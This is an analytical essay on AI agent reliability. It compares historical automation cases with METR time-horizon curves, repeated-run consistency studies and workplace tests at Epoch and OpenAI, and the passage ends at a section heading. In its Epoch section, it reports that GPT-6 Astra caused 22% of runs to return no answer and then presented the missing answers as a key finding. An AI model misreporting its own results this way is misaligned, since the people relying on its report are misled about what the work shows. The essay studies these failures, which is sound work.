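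Translation also came into wide use while it still made errors. Hassan and colleagues say that millions of people already relied on online translation in 2018, and many of them presumably couldn't read the original well enough to check. A rough translation is better than none for getting the gist of a news story or a menu. A court or a drug company has much more to lose from one wrong term, so it can make sense for them to pay a professional to check translations long after casual users have stopped worrying about errors.

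### The mail that machines couldn't read

The US Postal Service automated its sorting when its machines could read fewer than half of the addresses. If the software can't read an address, it sends a picture to a remote encoding centre, where a person at a keyboard (a "keyer") fills in what is missing. According to USPS's *Chapter 2*, the centre sends back a barcode electronically, and the letter stays in the automated stream. The keyer often needs only a few keystrokes, because the software passes on whatever it could read.

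The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994. It was expected to operate for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). Within three years there were 55 centres, and their staff handled 19 billion images in 1997. The centres at one time employed about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine.

Software then took over most of the address reading. Tech Monitor reports that it read 2% of handwritten addresses in 1995 and 86% after later upgrades. For printed addresses, the share rose from 35% to 93%. John Rapp, a postal official, expected more centres to close, but he told Route Fifty in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) that they might never become obsolete, because there could always be some mail that computers can't read. Ten years later, a manager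 still described the centres as a "temporary solution" in USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009).

USPS (2024) says machines could read about 99% of addresses by 2024. One centre, in Salt Lake City, was left to handle the rest, with more than 730 staff and about 2.3 million images a day. The daily average in 1997 was about 52 million. The fall came partly from better software and partly from people sending fewer handwritten letters, so the figures don't describe a fixed set of mail. Taken at face value, the unreadable share fell from over half to about 1% in 25 to 30 years, or roughly a tenfold drop (one nine) every 15 to 20 years.

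Of the four cases, this is the best example of how the last errors can persist, and of why they need not matter much. The centre was meant to be temporary and has lasted three times as long as planned, but the work left for people has shrunk to a small fraction of what it was.

The arrangement works because the software can usually detect when it has failed. A keyer can deal with a rejected address in a few seconds, whereas a misread one sends the letter to the wrong town. (The 99% figure counts addresses that machines can read and doesn't measure how many they read wrongly.) Systems built on language models may be worse at rejecting what they can't read. *Mega-ASR* (2026) gives an example from speech, which its developers chose to show off their own model. Given the same faint recording, Qwen3-ASR returned an empty transcript and Gemini 3 Pro returned fluent sentences unrelated to what the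 speaker said. The empty transcript is more useful because a program can detect it and pass the recording to a person. A language model reading a smudged envelope could similarly supply a plausible street name that isn't in the address.

### Robots that work where nothing varies

Factory robots owe much of their reliability to their controlled surroundings. If every part arrives in the same position and a fence keeps people out, a robot can repeat one movement all day and almost never meet a situation its engineers didn't plan for. Unusual situations still occur outside the fence, but the robot doesn't have to handle them.

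Tesla tried to automate much more of its assembly line for the Model 3. Elon Musk boasted in 2017 that its robots would give the company an advantage over established carmakers, as Business Standard recalls. Tesla aimed to build 5,000 of the cars a week but was making about 2,000 at the end of March 2018, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk Says 'Humans Are Underrated'*. Musk said a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" had not worked and Tesla had got rid of it, Gizmodo Australia reports. He called the excessive automation a mistake, and *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) describes him turning back to human workers. Tesla had other problems too, so the shortfall can't be attributed to the robots alone.

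Picking varied objects off a shelf is a purer test, because nobody can standardise everything a shop sells. Amazon ran a contest for it in 2015, using a simplified version of filling an order. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of the 26 teams. One entrant, *DoraPicker* (2016), tried three grippers on 30 objects. The soft gripper could hold most of them, the suction gripper suited light items on the shelf, and the mechanical hand gripped firmly but was no use for reaching into the shelf. A gripper that had managed every other product could therefore still fail on a new one.

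A year later the problem was much the same. Abbeloos, Gouwens and colleagues, who entered the 2016 contest, wrote in *Team Applied Robotics* (2017) that vision, planning and grasping had each progressed a lot but were still difficult to combine into a reliable system. These results are about a decade old, and robots that use current AI models may do far better. But the results show how wide the gap was between a fixed routine, which factories had already automated, and a job that a new warehouse worker learns in a day.

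### Whether new methods ended the slow stretches

| Technology | Worked early in easy conditions | How errors fell | What dealt with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Reading aloud, below 5% error by 1996 | 43% to 5.1% on Switchboard, 1995–2017, with a stall in the mid-2000s | Speakers correct their own text |
| Translation | Single news sentences, 2018 | No single measure covers the whole history | Casual readers put up with errors |
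| Address reading | Some printed mail, 1995 | Unreadable share from over half to 1%, 1990s–2024 | Keyers at remote centres |
| Factory robots | Repeated movements in a fixed setting | Mostly by removing variety | People do the varied work |

Speech recognition is the best precedent for expecting AI agents to become reliable quickly. Neural networks cut its error rate to about 5% by 2017, after several years of results near 15% that a forecaster in, say, 2008 could reasonably have taken for a floor. A plateau under one method is therefore weak evidence of how the next method will perform, and the next method is hard to predict.

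But new methods tend to fix the common failures and leave the rare ones. Speech systems have improved for another decade since the claims of human parity, and they still fail in noisy rooms. Software upgrades raised the share of handwritten addresses that machines could read from 2% to 86% fairly quickly, but decades later the Postal Service was still paying people to type in addresses the machines couldn't read.

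A new method can also introduce new errors. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that the large version of OpenAI's Whisper did worse than the small one on Indian-accented English because it invented text. Neural translation was more fluent than the systems it replaced, and Läubli and colleagues cite evidence that this made its errors harder to notice. If the same happens with agents, they could fail less often while their remaining failures take longer to find.

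### Cases chosen with hindsight

All four histories are long, but that is partly why people still write about them, and there is less to say about problems that machines solved quickly. Xiong and colleagues mention several on which computers had already matched or beaten people by 2016, including the transcription of carefully read newspaper text. The agencies that funded speech research started with small vocabularies, then moved to newspaper text, broadcast news and finally telephone conversations. Because researchers move on to a harder task each time, the field always seems stuck on its last few errors.

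Lists like this one are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out technologies that never became reliable enough to sell. Including those would make the last errors look more persistent.

Even within one technology, the conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. In one study, the same speech recognition systems in 2026 had an error rate of around 1% on studio speech and 39% or more in a crowded room. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that errors decline smoothly until almost none are left, or the second to argue that the last errors persist.

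Forecasts made at the time are a partial remedy, since the forecasters didn't know the outcome. IBM's forecast about average accuracy on a fixed test was, if anything, too cautious. The plan for the Salt Lake City centre to last ten years and Musk's hopes for his robots both required machines to handle nearly everything, and both were too optimistic. Rapp, who doubted that computers would ever read all the mail, has been right for at least 25 years. Four forecasts can't establish a rule, and people remember striking predictions better than dull ones, but these suggest treating forecasts about the average separately from those about the last few percent.

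The time these technologies took to improve is the part of their history that applies least well to agents. IBM and Microsoft trained their Switchboard systems on about 2,000 hours of conversation, all of which people had to record and transcribe. Developers of agents can generate practice tasks automatically, so they could make in a few years the progress that took speech recognition 20, at least on failures that their simulations include.

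## Do high success rates improve as fast as 50% success?

AI agents have a much shorter history than speech recognition, but METR has measured most of it on one scale, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. For the best agents, that length has grown exponentially since 2019. Marcus objected that succeeding half the time isn't reliable performance. Whether the task length for 99% success is growing as fast depends on how steeply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and on whether that slope is changing between generations of agents.

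### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can. The METR researcher David Rein gives examples in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking the file most likely to contain a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a table takes minutes, and repairing a neural network that somebody has scrambled takes about eight hours.

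METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. It leaves out failed attempts. Rein accepts that a competent person's failure is evidence that the task is harder, but says METR would need more people per task to use that evidence well.

Each agent then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the runs, and staff check suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

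*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. The larger *β* is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*) and the 99% horizon is *h* × 99^(−1/*β*), so *h* and *β* determine the horizon at every success rate.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

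### How much the choice of curve matters

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. METR has since changed its tasks and its fitting method, but the old figures are good enough to illustrate the calculation.

If GPT-5 had a constant risk of failing per minute, as Ord first proposed, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant risk predicts. A logistic curve through both of METR's points has a slope of 0.81. Other analysts have fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*), which can also pass through both points. In this curve, the risk per minute can fall as the task goes on.

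| Success rate | Constant risk | Weibull curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

The last two columns agree exactly at 50% and 80% and almost agree at 90%, but differ by a factor of two at 99% and nearly four at 99.9%. METR's shortest tasks take people a few seconds, so METR has almost no data to check the 99.9% figures in those columns, which depend almost entirely on the formula.

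The choice of curve matters much less near 50% success. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted exponential and logistic curves to AI models' results on mathematical programming problems. Both curves gave similar horizons and ranked the models in much the same order.

We also can't estimate an agent's reliability on short tasks by treating them as the start of long ones. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps, and accuracy fell even on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the models' instructions.

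### What happens if the slope changes

If every agent's success curve has the same slope, the 80% and 99% horizons are fixed fractions of the 50% horizon, and all three double together. If newer agents have flatter curves, the 80% and 99% horizons grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, GPT-5's successors would raise it tenfold in about a year, and the other two horizons would also rise tenfold only if the slope stayed the same.

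| | GPT-5 | Tenfold growth, same slope (0.81) | Tenfold growth, flatter slope (0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2 h 17 min | 22 h 50 min | 22 h 50 min |
| 80% horizon | 25 min | 4 h 10 min | 2 h 5 min |
| 99% horizon | 29 s | 4 min 52 s | 29 s |

In the last column, the 80% horizon has grown fivefold, but the 99% horizon hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the 50% and 80% figures would think reliability was improving quickly.

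If the slope *β* stays fixed, the failure rate falls steadily as the horizon *h* grows. When failures are rare, the failure rate on tasks of length *t* is approximately (*t*/*h*)^*β*, so each doubling of the horizon cuts it by the same factor. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a tenfold cut, or one more "nine" of reliability, takes about 3.3*D*/*β* months. With GPT-5's slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months, each nine would take about 15 months. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, each would take a little over 28 months, which is within the 20 to 30 months implied by Karpathy's figures from Tesla, the experience that made him pessimistic.

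METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, but it reasons that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends and that higher ones should too. GPT-5 fits that pattern, raising the record 50% horizon from 110 minutes to 137 and the record 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25, about a quarter in each case. But 80% success still means one failure in five, and the table shows how much the result at 99% could differ.

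### Did the horizons separate in early 2026?

Some readers of METR's chart thought so. For OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon was four to seven times as long as the 80% horizon. In METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was more than ten times as long.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons came from a mistake in METR's use of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. When METR (2026) corrected it in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. If the 80% horizon did not change, a 20% fall would lower a ratio between the two from 10 to 8, which is still unusually high.

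The corrected figures for Opus 4.6 also suggest divergence. Its 50% horizon was 719 minutes, while the longest 80% horizon of any model around that time was about 70 minutes. If that 80% horizon was Opus 4.6's, its logistic curve had a slope of about 0.6, which would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. That is no better than GPT-5's, even though Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was five times as long.

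The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. METR's suite at the time had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the suite could also change the horizon estimates substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228.

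The method can also show a divergence that doesn't exist. METR acknowledges that, because the curve has only two parameters, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. If a new agent matches the old one on every task of up to an hour and also solves a few of the longest, the fitted curve has to flatten to fit the new successes. This lowers the curve at the short end and shortens the 80% horizon, even though the agent hasn't become worse at any task.

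### One slope or many

METR suggested that a more flexible curve would avoid this problem, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted one to METR's results for 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They first compared two simpler versions of the logistic curve, one with a separate slope for each model, as METR uses, and one with the same slope for all models. They fitted each version to four-fifths of the task families and tested its predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been used for testing. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures, confirming an earlier result by METR's researchers.

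This is the best evidence against divergence in the data up to May 2026. If the slopes of successive models had differed greatly, a curve that ignored the differences should have predicted worse. But a shared slope can also predict better because separate slopes are noisy, and two or three recent models with flatter curves would have little effect on the result among 26 models. The measures that focused on particular success rates used 50% and 80%, so the comparison provides little evidence about 99%.

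The flexible curve also showed that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Above and below that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch also affects the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies within the stretch, so a slight improvement could lengthen it several times over. Its 50% horizon is already past the stretch. The ratio between the two can therefore change a lot as a model's horizons move through the stretch, even if its failure rates fall steadily.

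### Hard tasks and unreliable runs

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and an agent may produce a flat curve by failing the harder ones every time, so a flat curve does not necessarily mean that the agent is erratic.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The length of an 80% horizon depends heavily on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or the average over all tasks of a given length. The average includes tasks the agent almost never solves, so it drops below 80% at much shorter lengths than success on a typical task does. The average matters to a customer who has to accept whatever tasks come in, while one who can choose suitable tasks cares about success on a typical task.

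Repeated runs help to separate the two kinds of failure. Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, calculated the task length at which agents succeed on four runs out of four half the time. On average across METR's models, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, an agent would need an 84% success rate on each run to get four out of four half the time. On a curve like GPT-5's, the task length for 84% success is nearly eight times shorter than the 50% horizon. The measured gap is much smaller, so much of the decline in METR's curves seems to come from tasks that an agent consistently can't do. Further training could fix those failures without making the agent more consistent on other tasks.

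### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 METR's suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a suite with much longer tasks and found that the exponential trend had held. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgment.

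The update is strong evidence that the 50% horizon hasn't stalled, but its implications for dependable work still depend on the slope. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and GPT-5's slope of 0.81, the 80% horizon is about 7 hours and the 99% horizon is about eight and a half minutes. With a slope of 0.6, they are 4 hours and just over a minute.

Even with the flatter curve, high reliability may not take long to reach if the curve stops flattening. To succeed 99% of the time on one-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 280 hours with the steeper curve, or 2,100 hours with the flatter one. If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would take 10 months to reach 280 hours and 21 months to reach 2,100. The 99% horizon would stop growing for years only if each new generation of agents had a flatter curve than the last.

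Such dates also assume that the trend continues. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth trends to the data from before the update. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks may not follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If difficulty flattens again among tasks that take people several days, the horizon will grow quickly across that range and then appear to slow down.

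Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that agents do far worse on real work. Naam converted the best general capability score on 1 September into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's estimate for its own (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models gave smaller gaps of 33 and 41 times. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

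Naam's figures are all for 80% success, so they show a gap between benchmarks and office work, not between 80% and 50% success. One reply is that some real requests are impossible, and a few of them are enough to shorten the horizon at a high success rate. If a tenth of requests at every length were impossible, an agent with GPT-5's curve on the rest would have an 80% horizon of 11 minutes instead of 25, and no 95% horizon. Even an agent that completed every possible request would succeed only 90% of the time, so it would have no 95% horizon either. But impossible requests alone would not explain slow growth in horizons.

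### How far errors in the human times matter

METR treats the human completion times as exact, though it often bases them on only a few successful attempts. In a LessWrong post from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

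An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't affect the comparison between success rates, because it changes the 50% and 99% horizons by that same factor. An error that grows with task length could distort the comparison. For example, if METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks, newer models would appear to have longer 50% horizons and flatter curves than they really do. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which is a bias of this kind that ErnestScribbler could not test.

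### Measuring agents against people

People fail long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be an unfair standard. Extending the fitted curve for METR's contractors to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%. An agent that completed 20% of such tasks would have a 50% horizon well below a month, but would be far more dependable on them than the people METR tested.

An alternative is to find the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as a person, which is where their success curves cross. On METR's 2025 data, GPT-5 did better than the contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. At that length, GPT-5's curve gives a success rate of only about 37%, so the contractors were also failing most of the time. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the same period.

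This measure grows so fast because people's success rate falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In a Weibull analysis by Hamilton that Zhao cites, the shape parameter *κ* was about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and a lower value means a flatter curve. As the agent's curve flattens towards the human one, the point where they cross moves quickly to longer tasks, and if the slopes become equal, the curves may not cross at all. This flattening makes agents look better by this measure, even though it would hold back the 99% horizon.

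The crossing point is also extremely sensitive to the human data. One calculation gave Claude Opus 4.5 a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That estimate fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that people with better incentives would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks. METR regards its contractors as a weak standard because they had limited incentives to persist and little background knowledge of each task.

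Comparing agents with people is most useful to an employer deciding who should do a week-long project that may well fail whoever does it. A bank that requires 99.9% success on two-minute payments needs to know the agent's error rate on those payments, because an agent can outperform METR's contractors on long projects and still get too many payments wrong.

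## Does reliability rise with capability in repeated and realistic work?

A horizon averages over many different tasks, so it can't show whether a better model is also more consistent on any one of them. Researchers can test this by giving each model the same task several times, or by giving it real work and judging the result as they would an employee's. Rabanser and colleagues have done the most thorough study of repeated tasks, which is the source of the claim that reliability has improved only slightly in 24 months.

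### Fifteen models, five attempts at every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The tasks included 165 from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant browses the web, handles files and combines what it finds. They also included 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

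The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed field names and date formats without changing the information. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

They calculated twelve metrics from these runs. Four compare repeated attempts by outcome, types of action, order of actions, and resources used. Three divide the agent's success rate under changed conditions by its rate under normal conditions. Another three assess the agent's confidence, and the last two record how often it broke rules and how much harm those violations did.

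The overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules and were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded. But they still often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. They also got better at giving higher confidence to successes than to failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

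An agent can be well calibrated and still unable to tell its failures from its successes. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its calibration is perfect, but its owner can't tell which results to check. Calibration can also improve just because the agent succeeds more often. An agent that always reports 95% confidence but succeeds 60% of the time is overconfident by 35 percentage points. If its successor also reports 95% confidence on every task and succeeds 95% of the time, the gap disappears, although the new model is no better at identifying its own mistakes.

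Most models handled broken tools and renamed fields well, but some still did worse when a request was reworded. These robustness scores are ratios of success rates, so they change little when rare failures become more common. An agent whose success rate falls from 99% to 98% when the wording changes scores 0.99, even though it now fails twice as often.

The overall score also covers much more than whether an agent succeeds every time. Only a ninth of it depends on whether repeated attempts have the same outcome. Another ninth depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, so an agent loses points for reaching the right answer by different routes, even though its customers would never notice. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied routes can be useful, and suggest leaving this part out when they are. A nearly flat overall score therefore doesn't mean that the failure rate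 was nearly flat.

### Why a better agent can score worse

The score for consistent outcomes has a more serious problem as a measure of progress. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *p* is one half. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1:

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)².

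| Success rate on a task | Failures per 100 attempts | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 90 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0, although it now fails half as often. One that goes from 10% to 90% gets no credit at all. (With only five attempts, measured scores are somewhat higher on average, about 0.2 instead of 0 for a task the agent solves half the time, but the pattern is the same.)

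The score is designed this way because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, so it is worth checking before putting an agent to work. But newer models have presumably learned to occasionally solve some tasks that older models never solved, and each of those tasks lowers their score. This might also help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

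A fairer test of progress would use only the tasks that an older model solved in all five attempts. If newer models failed some of these, they would have become less reliable on work that models could already do. If they were erratic only on harder tasks, their low consistency scores would mostly reflect growing capability.

The models also ran under slightly different settings. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so they probably ran with more randomness than the older models. They were still generally more reliable than models without reasoning, so the effect of this difference may be small.

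### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more capable is enough to make them consistent only in the limit of perfect accuracy, where a model always succeeds. They compare this to the fact that a perfectly accurate classifier treats every group fairly, which doesn't help anyone whose classifier makes mistakes. Today's models make mistakes, and two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

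The formula shows how accurate an agent has to be before the objection applies. If an agent's average success rate over a set of tasks is *p*, its average consistency score can't be lower than (2*p* − 1)², because the curve bends upwards. At 60% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so accuracy barely constrains consistency. At 95% the score must be at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96, so an agent's outcomes have to be consistent well before its accuracy is perfect.

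Rabanser and colleagues expect models to stay well below the accuracy that leaves little room for inconsistency, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That may be true of benchmarks, but an airline's refund requests don't get harder with each new model. On a fixed job, an agent can keep improving until it reaches that accuracy.

The argument about robustness is stronger. Even high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't limit how badly an agent might do when customers word their requests differently. A company would still need to test the agent on the variations its own customers produce, however well it scores on the original wording.

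### How an agent strays from a task it can do

In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), independent researcher Wilson Lee studied how an agent's successful runs differ from its failed ones. He used records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using tools such as calendars, online shops and databases. Across 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded every time in 12.5%, failed every time in 65.0% and had mixed results in 22.5%.

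Only about 15% of the failed runs were on tasks that the same model solved on another attempt; the rest were on tasks it never solved. Of the successful runs, 47% were on tasks that the same model failed on another attempt. But three attempts are too few to show that a model can't do a task. A model with a 20% chance of success would fail all three about half the time, so the true share of failures on tasks the models could do is probably higher than 15%.

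For each task, Lee identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one he was assessing. He then measured each run's adherence to this usual path:

adherence = tools in both the run and the usual set / tools in either.

If the usual set has five tools and a run uses four of them plus one other, its adherence is 4/6, or 0.67. On tasks where a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, adherence averaged 0.06 higher in its successful runs than in its failed ones. For a set of five tools, that difference is roughly equivalent to using one additional tool from outside the set in every three failed runs.

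The difference was not statistically significant at the halfway point and became clear only towards the end. An unusual tool call also raised the chance of another by 23 percentage points, the figure Wang and colleagues cite. Lee concludes that straying from the usual path causes failure, and that agents drift into it gradually rather than making one decisive early mistake.

The evidence that agents drift is stronger than the evidence that drift causes failure. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task rules out differences in capability or difficulty, but an agent may also use unusual tools because something has already gone wrong. The difference appears late in the runs, which fits both explanations equally well.

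A company could use the pattern whichever explanation is right. Lee estimates that if a monitor checked runs three-quarters of the way through and restarted the third with the lowest adherence, the success rate among those runs would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Across all runs, the success rate would rise by about 3 points, with a quarter more tool calls. This works only if the agent hasn't done anything irreversible before the restart, such as emailing a customer.

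Lee also says that greater capability alone can't make agents reliable. His data don't establish that, because they come from a single set of models, and the best of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded on only 38.6% of attempts. Much better models have since replaced it. Running them on the same tasks would show whether the share of mixed results shrinks as success rises, or whether new mixed results appear among the tasks that earlier models always failed.

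### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own office work. The October version gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

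The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

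The second mistake is more worrying because it is hard to spot in the finished report. A reader could see the cluttered chart at a glance, but would have to check the experiment's settings to learn that the finding was false.

Models that score 65% may be much less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Suppose a piece of work is acceptable only if it meets 20 requirements, and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,000 attempts. At 95%, it would do so 36% of the time, and it would need about 99.5% to produce acceptable work nine times in ten. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model's average score could rise for years before an employer accepted much of its work, and how acceptance could then rise very fast.

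Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful but hides progress, because the remaining tasks are always the ones that models can't yet do.

Newer models led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including the two in its title, which top the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. These results are about as current as any, and they show that the most capable models still fall short at one demanding employer. They are weaker evidence about consistency, because a model may have failed at work it can't do or at work it usually does well.

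### Judgment without quick feedback

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the reliability metrics, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed the attempt to measure them.

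Reinforcement learning has little feedback for training research judgment, because a researcher who picks a new direction may not learn for a year whether it was a good one. Better judgment could still come from larger models or skills that carry over from other training.

A model that never designs a useful test lacks capability. It isn't unreliable in the strict sense, because it fails every time and would get a perfect consistency score. If its successors produce a useful design one time in three, they will look less consistent, and their users will have to sort good designs from bad ones by hand.

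### Where this conflicts with the time horizons

OpenAI's records of its own research allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. A model with a 50% horizon of about 40 hours would succeed on 89% of three-hour tasks if METR's curve has a slope of 0.81, or 83% if the slope is 0.6, the two values that seemed plausible. OpenAI's agents therefore failed three to five times as often as the curve predicts.

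Part of the difference may arise because METR's contractors know little about a task before they start, so work that takes one of OpenAI's researchers three hours might take a contractor much longer. But with the steeper slope, contractors would need about 16 times as long to account for the whole gap, and familiarity alone may not explain a difference that large. Some of the researchers' requests may also have been impossible, or may have depended on knowledge that nobody gave the agent.

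The success rate of agents at OpenAI also falls slowly as tasks get longer. Naam puts the company's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. If that figure and the 46% describe the same kind of work, the curve through them has a slope of about 0.57, flatter than GPT-5's on METR's tasks. The agents would then be failing many short tasks as well as long ones, as we would expect if many failures are caused by a lack of context rather than by task length.

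The type of work made a large difference too, a pattern that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls a "jagged frontier". In Udinmwen's figures, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A manager who knew only how long a job would take a person could badly misjudge whether to give it to an agent.

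## Can benchmarks detect the last few percent of failures?
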